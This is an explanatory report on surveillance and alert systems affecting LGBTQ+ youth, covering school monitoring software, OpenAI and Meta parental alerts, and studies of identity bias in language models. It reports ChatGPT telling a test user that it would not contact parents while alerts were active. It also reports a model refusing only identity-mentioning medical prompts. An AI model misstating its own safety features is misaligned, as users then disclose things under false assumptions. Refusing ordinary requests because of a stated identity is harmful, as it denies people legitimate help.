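| School counsellor | 55% | 71% |
| Teacher | 44% | 62% |
| School administrator | 40% | 57% |
| Law enforcement | 39% | 54% |
| Parents, about a possible mental health crisis | 47% | 63% |

(The first four rows show the share of students who were comfortable with that person receiving monitoring data. The last shows the share who thought it appropriate to alert parents.)

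Only just over half of LGBTQ+ students said they were comfortable with counsellors, though this was more than for any other group. Seven in ten said that information revealing a student's sexual orientation or gender identity should not be shared with anyone.

### How many students does monitoring out?

In 2022, 13% of students at monitored schools said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. The figure rose to 19% in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Off Task* (2023), which also quotes a ninth-grader's parent who called the experience "very traumatic" for their son. Among LGBTQ+ students, the figure was 29% in 2022, and PinkNews' *AI in schools puts LGBTQ+ students at risk, new study reveals* (2023) reports the same figure for 2023. In the 2025 survey, outing was still a significant problem but no more common than in 2023–24.

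These percentages are not the share of students whom monitoring has outed, because many people can know about the same case. Suppose every student knows 200 schoolmates and hears whenever monitoring outs one of them. If it outs one student in 1,000, the share who know of at least one case is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18%

This is close to the 19% in the survey. The true rate could be higher, since many outings stay secret, or lower, since students may blame the software for something that spread as gossip. LGBTQ+ students may report more cases partly because they have more LGBTQ+ friends. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 6,000 cases among the 6 million students whose accounts Gaggle scans. A survey could measure the rate much better by asking LGBTQ+ students only about themselves.

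### When staff have to tell parents

Once a teacher or counsellor knows that a student is transgender, school policy or state law may determine whether the parents find out. *Hand in Hand* asked teachers what happens at their school when a student wants to use a different name or pronouns. Some schools require staff to tell parents, some let staff decide, and others forbid staff to tell parents without the student's permission. Between 23% and 29% of teachers reported each of these policies.

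State laws also vary in what schools must tell parents. A 2023 Indiana law requires schools to notify a parent when a student asks to change their name or pronouns. A monitoring alert involves no such request, so such a law may not apply. Alabama's Vulnerable Child Compassion and Protection Act of 2022 is broader, forbidding school staff to withhold from parents that a student's perception of their own gender differs from their sex. A counsellor who learned this from an alert might have little freedom to keep it private.

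California, by contrast, barred school districts in 2024 from requiring staff to out students. But such protections are under pressure. *Anti-LGBTQ+ forced outing policies in schools harm student safety* (Gibson, 2026), a commentary that opposes compulsory disclosure, describes the Supreme Court's ruling of 2 March 2026 in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* as part of a campaign against them. Education Week's *Student Privacy* reports that the federal government is also increasingly citing student privacy laws in disputes with school districts over gender identity.

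Monitoring makes these disputes harder for schools because it creates records. FERPA, the main federal law on student records, gives parents a right to inspect their child's education records. If a stored alert counts as an education record, a school might have to show it to the parents even if it wanted to protect the student. Cai points out that an exception in FERPA lets schools share student data with contractors such as Gaggle without parental consent.

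### Lawsuits over the scanning itself

In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, arguing that its monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. Several were student journalists, who allege that the district promised to exempt their work from Gaggle but never did (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The district denies violating students' rights. It had let its $162,000 contract with Gaggle lapse that summer (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*).

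The district kept monitoring, however. It switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote or a mention in its court filings, as the Lawrence Journal-World revealed in *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). Student journalists requested records about the change and waited months for them. A federal judge found that the district had broken the state's open records law and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees.

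A jury trial is due to begin on 4 January 2027. The district argues that it needs such software to comply with laws including the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). That federal law requires schools that receive certain funds to block obscene content and monitor what minors do online, but Cai argues that it was never meant to justify constant surveillance.

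In an Arizona case, *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, a student was at home drafting an email on a school laptop to ask about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes, including one about a school shooting, and never sent the email. The monitoring software captured the shooting joke, the principal phoned his mother within an hour, and the school suspended him. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, thinks the student has a strong case because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that schools have very limited power over what students say off campus.

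The Arizona case is relevant to both suicide and outing, although neither lawsuit is about them. If software can capture deleted text, a teenager who types a message coming out to a friend, then deletes it without sending it, could still be outed.

### Does monitoring save lives?

Gaggle says its software helped save the lives of 1,562 students who were planning or attempting suicide in a single school year, according to Youth Today's *How the rise of school surveillance software affects LGBTQ students*. The company also pointed out that LGBTQ+ youth are at higher risk. This is a serious argument for monitoring. Many LGBTQ+ young people who want counselling never get it, often because they are afraid to ask, and an alert can bring help to those who would not ask.

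School staff describe such cases. The Vancouver counsellor said that families often had no idea their child was struggling until the school called. Another valued meeting students she had not known. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages for staff to find, knowing that they read what the software flagged.

Gaggle's figure of 1,562 lives is better understood as its own count of students in serious danger. It is too high to be a believable count of deaths prevented. Among 6 million students, it would mean 26 deaths averted per 100,000 a year, nearly twice the suicide rate for Americans aged 15 to 24. Many of the students are younger, and suicide rates are lower at those ages. Most of the 1,562 would almost certainly have survived without an alert, as most people who plan or attempt suicide do. Some may well have got help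 sooner, but Gaggle has not published data that would let outsiders check.

In a 2023 report, researchers at RAND, a research institute, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from school monitoring software, and no comprehensive study of how it affects youth suicide prevention, according to Bryan and Lurye. One of the researchers, Benjamin Boudreaux, told the reporters that more alerts won't improve prevention if a school has too few counsellors. Citron (2024), in the *Stanford Law Review*, also sees little evidence that the systems work as intended.

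A US Senate investigation of four companies, including Gaggle and GoGuardian, warned that their products could out LGBTQ+ students and lead schools to discipline them disproportionately. GoGuardian replied that it collects no demographic data about students, to protect their privacy. Without that data, the company cannot check whether its software makes more mistakes about LGBTQ+ students. Most schools couldn't check either, since only 21% of teachers in the 2025 survey said their school's official records had a category for transgender students.

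The Trevor Project returned a $25,000 donation from Gaggle in 2022 because of the effect of Gaggle's monitoring software on LGBTQ+ students. Unlike that software, the charity's own classifier handled only messages from people who had asked for help.

Schools may also fail to act on problems they already know about. The school district in Owasso, Oklahoma, received nearly 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 281 for suicide and 168 for harassment. In 2024 a nonbinary student at its high school died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment, most of it homophobic bullying. One death is not enough evidence to judge whether alerts prevent others, but software adds little if a school does not act on what families have already reported.

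Monitoring may also make students less willing to write about their problems. One Owasso student stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. *Orwell's Classroom*, a report by the campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, describes a transgender 13-year-old whose teacher asked students to share something important. He wrote about a past suicide attempt and the therapy that followed. Gaggle reported him, and school officials reacted as though he were in crisis. Students who fear being outed have the most reason to stop writing about their problems, so monitoring could be least effective for them.

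### A trial that could answer the question

A randomised trial would show most clearly whether the software affects suicide attempts. Schools that want the software could be randomly assigned to get it now or two years later, with all schools keeping their ordinary web filters. Researchers would compare suicide attempts in the two groups, using anonymous surveys and, if possible, hospital records.

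Deaths are too rare to serve as the main outcome. Detecting a 20% fall from 14 deaths per 100,000 students a year would take about 2.5 million students in each group, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Detecting a fall in attempts from 9.5% to 7.6% of students would take about 3,400 per group if researchers could assign students individually.

The trial would need to be larger because it would have to assign whole schools to groups, and students at the same school tend to resemble one another. With 500 students answering at each school and a slight resemblance between them (an intraclass correlation of 0.01), it would need about 41 schools per group. If 16% of students were LGBTQ+, as in the California survey, each group would include about 3,300 LGBTQ+ students, enough to detect a fall in their attempt rate from 20% to 16%.

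A third group of schools could spend the same money on counselling. Vancouver's latest contract costs $328,036 for three years, or $5 per student a year, which is roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. A cheap program might be worthwhile even if its benefit is small, but only if its harm is smaller. The surveys should therefore also include questions about whether an alert had outed students, whether it had led to a police visit, and whether they had stopped looking for help online.

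Students would have to answer on paper or on a device outside the school's system. In one of the Vancouver screenshots, a high school student described transphobic slurs and racist bullying in an online survey whose creator had promised confidentiality.

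## Chatbots that alert parents

OpenAI and Meta send their alerts straight to a parent, whereas a school that receives an alert can talk to the student before it phones home. OpenAI began sending alerts in September 2025, a month after a California family sued it over the death of their 16-year-old son. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Meta followed in July 2026 with alerts about conversations with Meta AI, its chatbot on Instagram.

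### How the two systems work

OpenAI can alert a parent only if the parent and the teenager have linked their ChatGPT accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. Many more teenagers are in the chatbot's teen mode, which sends no alerts without a linked parent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), teen mode turns on automatically for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18.

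Under OpenAI's current rules, a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent (*Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, help page, late October 2026). A teenager with hostile parents can therefore refuse to link accounts, but cannot unlink them later without OpenAI telling the parents. Meta describes its rules in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026).

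| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Meta (Meta AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts covered | Teenagers linked to a parent or guardian | Teenagers whose parents use Instagram's supervision tools, in the US, UK, Australia and Canada since July 2026 and worldwide by the end of the year |
| What triggers an alert | A serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | Signs that the teenager may be thinking about suicide or self-harm |
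| Human review | Yes for self-harm and eating; may differ for closed accounts | Yes, for every chat the software flags |
| What the parent receives | The type of concern and sources of support | A notification and expert advice on how to talk about it |
| Conversation included? | No | No exact messages |

The companies treat doubtful cases differently. OpenAI's reviewers look for a serious concern. Meta alerts the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that this will sometimes worry parents for no reason. Because teenagers often joke about death, Meta's policy could produce many false alarms, even with a person checking each chat.

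Meta also gives supervising parents information even when a teenager has shown no sign of distress. Parents can see up to ten topics that their teenager has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) says the list includes topics on which the chatbot declined to answer. Teenagers can see the same list. If a topic label mentioned sexuality or gender, it could out the teenager.

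Neither OpenAI nor Meta has described a finished procedure for calling emergency services about a chat. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was still working out when to do this, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. Its current help page tells parents to call emergency services themselves and does not mention OpenAI calling them. In July 2026, Meta was building a way to alert emergency services about adults' and teenagers' conversations with Meta AI. It already alerts them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025.

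### Two alerts on one test account

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT's alerts between July and September 2026. Its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Staff posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before teen mode launched on 18 August and half after. Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number.

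| Test | Accounts | What testers sent | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before teen mode | One, age 13 | 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource | 2, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
| After teen mode | One, age 13 | 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource | 2, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
| New accounts | More than a dozen, with no earlier chats | Explicit conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour | None |

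(Every account in the table was linked to a parent account.)

News coverage such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) led with the second row, but two alerts from 450 prompts is not a detection rate. Psychiatrists had judged that 199 of the prompts needed no crisis resource. Other prompts covered conditions such as psychosis, for which OpenAI does not promise an alert. All 450 came from one account, and the parent linked to it received one alert about self-harm and one about disordered eating. A parent who has already been warned doesn't need an alert for every message. It is fairer to criticise the lack of a conversation time in either alert and the lack of a reminder as the crisis talk continued.

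The results from the new accounts are more worrying. Testers posed as four teenagers, one suicidal, one injuring herself and two with eating disorders, and wrote openly about these problems from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

OpenAI objected that most of this testing may have finished before the alerts were active. It told the Institute that alerts start about three hours after accounts are linked, because it first checks that the adult is the parent. The August version of OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, did not mention this delay, and the company added it to its guidance after the tests. The Institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion because none had produced an alert.

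How many had been linked for long enough matters a great deal, and the Institute does not give the number. If n eligible conversations all pass without an alert, the highest chance of an alert per conversation that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 13 eligible conversations, the limit is about 21%, which would be a very poor detection rate for explicit messages. With only five, the limit is 45%, so the test would still indicate a serious problem, but with much less certainty.

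The Institute suspects that alerts depend on weeks of troubling conversations rather than on how serious a single one is. The dates of its tests fit this theory poorly. The self-harm alert in the second row is from 28 August, and testing after the launch began only on 25 August. Unless testers had used that account before, it had a few days of history at most. Testers could check whether the activation delay was the cause by leaving new accounts linked for a day before starting the same conversations.

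ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. OpenAI also consulted the nonprofit on the original parental controls. These ties give Common Sense Media little reason to exaggerate the faults.

OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on the day the test results came out. The figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, are about time. Fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the cases where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. These figures do not show how many teenagers were in distress or how many parents received an alert. They also do not show whether the reminders worked, because some of those chats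 would have ended anyway.

### Misses without false alarms

Scripted accounts are well suited to finding missed cases because the testers know what their invented teenager has disclosed and can count a miss if no alert comes. With real users, OpenAI would rarely learn of a crisis that its software had missed. However, scripted tests probably overstate how often the software detects risk, because real teenagers often hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them.

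The same accounts can't be used to estimate how often real parents get an alert when their child is safe, because the test used only four invented teenagers, all of them in crisis. That frequency depends on how often the software and the reviewers mistake one of the millions of ordinary conversations about song lyrics, homework and bad days for a crisis.

According to ABC7 News, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. At that rate, there would be about 1,500 cases a week among a million linked teenagers. If the system caught 80% of them and had a specificity of 99.9%, it would send 1,200 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At a specificity of 99%, it would send nearly 10,000 false alerts, and only one alert in nine would be correct. Human reviewers should remove many of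 the false alerts, but OpenAI has not said what share of its alerts are correct.

The test also does not show whether the alerts work differently for LGBTQ+ youth. The Institute does not describe any of its four invented teenagers as LGBTQ+. Its wider set of prompts included questions about coming out, and the Institute found the chatbot's advice generally suitable for the user's age.

### When the parent is the danger

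One of the four invented teenagers was Amara, who was 14 and suicidal. Her mother was dead and she lived with an abusive father. A tester writing as Amara told ChatGPT that contacting "my dad" would put her life in danger. The Institute treated the lack of a parental alert as a failure, but a girl in Amara's position would need a different adult to be told, because her only living parent is the man she fears.

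There is still a strong case for telling parents, because they are usually the people who can sit with a child through the night, make the home safer and arrange treatment. Larry Magid, who runs the internet safety nonprofit ConnectSafely, supports Meta's alerts. He believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. In OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), Vidhya Ramalingam, the founder of Moonshot, which works to prevent online violence, calls notifying a parent "a critical first step". Each statement appears in an announcement by the company whose alerts it supports, and neither deals with parents who are themselves the threat.

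For LGBTQ+ youth, this is more than a rare exception. Suppose 16% of teenagers are LGBTQ+, as in the California school survey, and that suicidal thoughts are as common as in the CDC's 2023 data, at 41% for lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning students and 13% for heterosexual ones. LGBTQ+ teenagers would then make up

(0.16 × 0.41) / (0.16 × 0.41 + 0.84 × 0.13) = 38%

of all teenagers with suicidal thoughts. Only 52% of respondents in The Trevor Project's 2025 survey said their home supported their identity. If these figures carried over to linked accounts, nearly one correct alert in five would go to a home that the teenager did not consider supportive. The true share is probably lower, because people with hostile parents have more reason to refuse the link. Many unsupportive parents would also still respond well to a suicidal child.

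Just under half of the LGBTQ+ students in the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2022 survey thought it appropriate to alert parents to a possible mental health crisis. The Trevor Project returned Gaggle's donation out of concern about outing, but that decision was about school software, not chatbot alerts.

It is not known how often chatbot alerts reveal to parents that a teenager is LGBTQ+. OpenAI's help page and Meta's announcement give no figures and do not mention LGBTQ+ users, so the documented cases in schools are the closest evidence. Neither company explains what its reviewers do when a teenager writes that a parent is violent. Tech Edition (2025) noted this gap when OpenAI launched its parental controls.

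### Who should be told, and how much

Both companies leave the conversation out of the alert, which removes the most direct way of outing someone and is a clear improvement on Gaggle's screenshots. But a parent who learns that their child may be suicidal will ask why, and a frightened or angry parent may demand the phone and read the chats.

The Institute wants OpenAI to include the time of the conversation and more detail about it in its alerts, because parents cannot do much with a vague warning. But if a boy's crisis began when his boyfriend left him, that detail could reveal what he is hiding from his parents. OpenAI could meet most of the parents' need by stating when the conversation took place and how urgent the reviewer thought it was, without giving the reason for the distress.

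Letting teenagers choose the adult would help more. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature already lets users name one person for the company to notify about a serious suicide concern, but it is open only to people aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea). A 17-year-old lesbian therefore can't name her aunt and can link her account only to a parent or guardian. If she has two parents, she can at least invite the more sympathetic one, since an account can be linked to only one parent.

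Extending Trusted Contact to minors raises two problems. An OpenAI representative defended the slow linking process to Tech Times UK by asking what would happen if the company connected a teenager to "a bad actor", and an adult who grooms teenagers would want to become their trusted contact. Parents would also object to a company telling a teacher, but not them, about their child's suicidal thoughts. Limiting the choice to relatives and school counsellors, and checking who they are before any crisis, would reduce the risk of grooming. It would not settle the parents' objection, which is about whether a teenager may ever keep suicidal thoughts from a parent.

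Referring a teenager to a crisis line doesn't alert anyone at home, and it can help teenagers who have no linked parent. It works only if the chatbot offers the referral and the teenager uses it. For the 201 prompts that the psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis response, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before teen mode and 23% after. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%. The Institute cautions that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so teen mode may not be the cause.

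According to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, OpenAI responds that its own, larger data show an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be correct, because the total can rise if more teenagers are chatting or if the chatbot offers help where nobody needs it. In the test, the chatbot gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that did not call for one. Teenagers who see the same hotline number under every answer may stop noticing it.

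Which crisis line a chatbot suggests also matters, because many callers to LGBTQ+ youth lines would not contact any other kind. A chatbot could list an LGBTQ+ youth line alongside the general one in every crisis reply. It would then not have to guess who is LGBTQ+, and nobody who saw the reply could infer from it that the user is.

A short delay would let teenagers object before their parents hear anything, but neither company describes offering one. OpenAI has committed to send alerts within an hour, which includes time for human review. During that review, ChatGPT could ask the teenager whether telling this parent would be unsafe, and the reviewer would see the answer before deciding. For someone in immediate danger, even a few minutes could be too long. The Institute found that some mental health apps for teenagers led to a call to a parent within 15 minutes of a first disclosure.

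Teenagers can object only if they know that an alert is possible. During the test, one tester used a 16-year-old's account with parental alerts turned on, and ChatGPT said it would not contact parents. A gay teenager who believed this might disclose far more than he otherwise would. ChatGPT should at least describe the alerts accurately when asked.

A teenager's objection also should not automatically cancel the alert, because people in a crisis often take back what they have said. When a tester who had described symptoms of psychosis then said it was all a joke, ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult. If a teenager objects because a parent is violent or would throw them out, the reviewer could contact another adult the teenager has named, or pass the case to a crisis service whose counsellors can ask what is happening at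 home.

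## Testing whether a stated identity changes a model's judgement

In a counterfactual test, researchers give a language model two copies of a text that differ only in the identity of the person described, and compare the answers. Outsiders can run this test even though they cannot see the conversations behind OpenAI's and Meta's alerts, and so cannot count how often either system is wrong about LGBTQ+ teenagers. The test also requires no data on anyone's sexual orientation or gender identity, and most studies of suicide risk classifiers have lacked such data.

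Testers start with a text that mentions no identity, such as a description of a patient's symptoms or a post about feeling hopeless. They make copies that each add one detail ("I'm gay", "I'm trans"), give every copy to the model with the same question, and compare the answers case by case. Good tests also include copies with "I'm straight" and with a neutral detail such as "I'm a student", because any extra sentence can change a model's output. If "gay" and "straight" have the same effect, the model is reacting to any mention of sexuality.

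An average can hide changes in individual ratings. Suppose that adding "I'm gay" to 100 texts moves 12 from low risk to high and 10 from high to low. The share rated high rises by only two percentage points, although 22 ratings have changed. Some might have changed anyway, since many models give varying answers to the same prompt. Running each text through the model several times without changing it shows how much of the change could be due to this variation.

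### A thousand emergency cases

The best-known test of this kind in medicine appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers (*Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement by Mount Sinai, the hospital group where most of the team worked). Half the cases were real and half synthetic (AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*). The models judged how urgent each case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to arrange a mental health assessment.

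For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. The researchers compared the models' answers with a baseline from physicians and with answers to the same cases without any stated identity. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, describes the six-to-sevenfold figure differently, as a comparison with other groups of patients. The review also reports that the study's overall pattern appeared in all nine models and held after correction for multiple tests.

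An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on subgroups. It tested GPT-4o and eight open models available in September 2024, using 500 synthetic cases and 23 patient backgrounds. Across all nine models, gay or lesbian patients, bisexual patients, transgender men and transgender women were significantly more likely than unlabelled patients to be recommended a mental health assessment. Transgender men and women were also slightly more likely to be classed as urgent cases and to be admitted to hospital.

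The preprint reports that the models recommended assessment about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual or unlabelled ones. This may be compatible with a sixfold increase if the figure means 32 percentage points rather than a relative increase of 32%. For example, if the models recommended assessment in 6% of unlabelled cases, an extra 32 points would bring the share to 38%, more than six times as high.

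The models differed widely on mental health assessment, where the average gap between a labelled group and the unlabelled cases ranged from 2.2% for Google's Gemma-2-9B to 25% for Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B. For urgency, no model's gap exceeded 2.3%. Omar and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor whether it is open affects the bias. They are right that size made no consistent difference, but the amount of bias would still have depended heavily on which model a hospital chose.

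### How physicians decided what was "indicated"

For the preprint, two physicians reviewed cases in which a label had led at least five of the nine models to recommend a mental health assessment that they had not recommended without it. The physicians found no clinical reason for the assessment in these cases. In one case, a 45-year-old had lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. The models recommended a mental health assessment if the patient was described as gay or lesbian, bisexual, transgender or nonbinary.

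They also recommended it for heterosexual patients in four of the five examples printed in the preprint. Doctors rarely write "heterosexual" in a note about back pain, so mentioning any orientation may suggest that it matters to the case. This cannot explain the whole effect, because heterosexual patients showed no significant increase overall.

The physicians reviewed only cases where a label had added a recommendation, so their review could not show how often the models failed to recommend an assessment that a patient needed. The published study's figure of six to seven times also depends heavily on how strict the physicians were. If they thought that 5 in 100 patients needed an assessment, the models would have recommended one for 30 to 35. If the physicians had thought that 15 needed one, the same recommendations would be only about twice the number needed.

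Omar and colleagues also challenged GPT-4o over 40 recommendations that it had made only for labelled patients. In 30 cases, its explanation referred to the patient's group, and the model withdrew 20 of these recommendations. In the other ten, its explanation did not openly acknowledge the label's influence, and the model withdrew four. These withdrawals are weak evidence that prompting can remove the bias, because language models often reverse an answer when a question implies that it was wrong. A fair check would also challenge correct recommendations and count how many the model withdrew.

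### Newer models

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases and 32 labels. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 called for mental health screening in 100% of cases, regardless of the symptoms.

The researchers compare GPT-5's 100% with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. Those two figures match the 2024 preprint's results for transgender men (40.6%) and unhoused patients (73.3%), but the preprint's results are increases over unlabelled patients, not the share flagged. If the figures come from there, the comparison does not show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4o, although GPT-5's result is still alarming.

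Effects can be much smaller on other material. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* tested ten models on patients with bowel problems. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.5 times as high for patients labelled as Black transgender women as for unlabelled patients (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.84). If the models recommended an assessment for 10% of unlabelled patients, they would recommend one for about 14% of Black transgender women.

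A label can also make a diagnosis less accurate. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, added one sentence about sexual orientation to 2,364 medical exam questions about adults and tested nine models. On open-ended versions, GPT-5.1 answered 69% correctly without a label. Its accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points when the added sentence described the patient as "homosexual" and by 0.6 when it described the patient as "heterosexual". In one case, the model replaced a correct explanation of kidney failure with one involving HIV, which nothing in the case suggested, and its confidence stayed high.

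That matters for any service that lets a model handle the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. But the pattern did not appear on 423 mental health questions, which covered psychiatry and substance use. "Homosexual" and "heterosexual" had similar effects in the four models for which Testoni and Calixto report results. The newest of these was GPT-4.1-mini. With so few questions, the test could have missed a small difference.

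### When identity should change the answer

Most of these tests treat any change in the model's judgement as an error. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, also included questions where a patient's identity should affect care. They wrote 38 prompts with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health and gave them to the May 2024 versions of four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and a private GPT-4 system at Stanford. Medically trained reviewers checked each answer for safety, privacy, accuracy and bias.

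Depending on the model, 43% to 62% of answers were inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 47% to 65% when it did not, so the models were about equally unreliable with both kinds of prompt. There were only 21 prompts of one kind and 17 of the other, too few to detect a modest difference, because a single answer changes a percentage by five or six points.

Gemini 1.5 Flash suggested sperm freezing to a transgender man, who does not produce sperm. Claude 3 Haiku gave a patient's history of male sexual partners as one reason to consider COVID-19. It also refused to answer three prompts, all of which mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity. Identity was relevant to the care of a bisexual man after condomless sex, because there was evidence that a preventive antibiotic works for men with male partners, but none of the models suggested it. None of the prompts asked a model to rate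 suicide risk.

### What the HALF benchmark covers

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that task. The benchmark combines 12 fairness tests and gives the most weight to uses where bias could do the most harm, including mental health. For the mental health tests, the team added demographic details to existing texts and measured how much each model's F1 changed. They tested eight models, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

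The details were gender, ethnicity and age, but not sexual orientation. The benchmark's overview does not specify whether "gender" includes transgender people. HALF follows the method of *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis* (2024), whose seven social factors included sexuality, so HALF could have included it too.

The part labelled "suicide risk detection" may not measure suicide risk detection either, because it uses the Stress Annotated Dataset (SAD), which other researchers built to sort short messages about everyday stress by cause. Six of the eight models had fairness scores between 0.61 and 0.66 out of 1, while the other two, both small Llama models, scored 0.20 and 0.12.

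HALF's main finding, that weighting by harm changes the ranking of models, seems to rest on a mistake. In the published table, each model's "unweighted" total is its score on one chatbot test. The table gives GPT-4.1 an unweighted total of 60, but its twelve scores average about 49, close to its weighted total of 48.

### One sentence added to a suicidal post

The most recent test, *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), is also the most relevant to suicide detection. The researchers added a sentence such as "I'm a lesbian" to the start of 654 posts from r/SuicideWatch and 500 posts about self-harm from another collection. They compared nine marginalised identities with four majority ones, two neutral details and no added sentence. Six models, from the older GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3.8 Flash, responded to every version.

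Each model recognised suicide risk at nearly the same rate for marginalised and majority identities, with a difference of less than two percentage points. The rate varied far more between models. Gemini recognised the risk in 96–98% of its answers, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini did so in about 50%, missing about half the suicidal posts in both groups.

This is the most reassuring result for LGBTQ+ people so far, but the posts were easy to classify. Goel and colleagues kept a post as suicidal only if a language model applying the Columbia scale's screening questions had twice found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in it. A stated identity is more likely to change the decision on an ambiguous post. The comparison also averages over nine identities, including Muslim and disabled people, so it could miss a change that affects only one group.

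The models' explanations for the distress did change with the stated identity. One writer was worried about her husband's reaction. A model wrote of shame about her emotions when she was described as "straight", and of shame about her bisexuality when she was described as "bisexual". The table gives the share of answers to the r/SuicideWatch posts that blamed the writer's identity without any basis in the post, for the two models that did so most often.

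| Added sentence | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm trans." | 6.9% | 9.9% |
| "I'm gay." | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| "I'm a lesbian." | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| "I'm bisexual." | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| "I'm straight." | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| "I'm cisgender." | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| None | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The posts in the last row mentioned no identity, yet GPT-5-nano, the model that scored the answers, recorded an identity as being blamed in 1% to 2% of cases. Gemini's figures for lesbian and bisexual writers are therefore barely distinguishable from scoring errors, but the figures for transgender writers are clearly higher.

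Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, found something similar when they gave ChatGPT 5.3 LGBTQIA+ and straight versions of 50 questions that people had sent to therapists. They ran each version three times in March 2026. ChatGPT mentioned the person's identity in at least one run for 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions, compared with 2 of the 50 straight ones. In nine versions, its answer focused on identity more than the question called for. The practical advice was broadly the same across versions.

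In one case, a woman who had not mentioned her sexual orientation asked about hearing voices, and ChatGPT answered as though she had said she was bisexual. The team opened a new chat for every question but used the ordinary app with its default settings, so information from earlier chats may have carried over. Testers can avoid this by using a connection that stores nothing between prompts.

### Should identity make any difference?

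Researchers disagree about what a fair answer would be. One view is that identity should make no difference when the symptoms are the same. Callihoo and colleagues propose a similar rule, that identity may affect an answer only if it is clearly connected to the person's concern. Omar and colleagues argue that LGBTQIA+ people's higher rates of mental illness come from discrimination and poor access to care, and that needless referrals could stigmatise patients or distract doctors from a physical illness.

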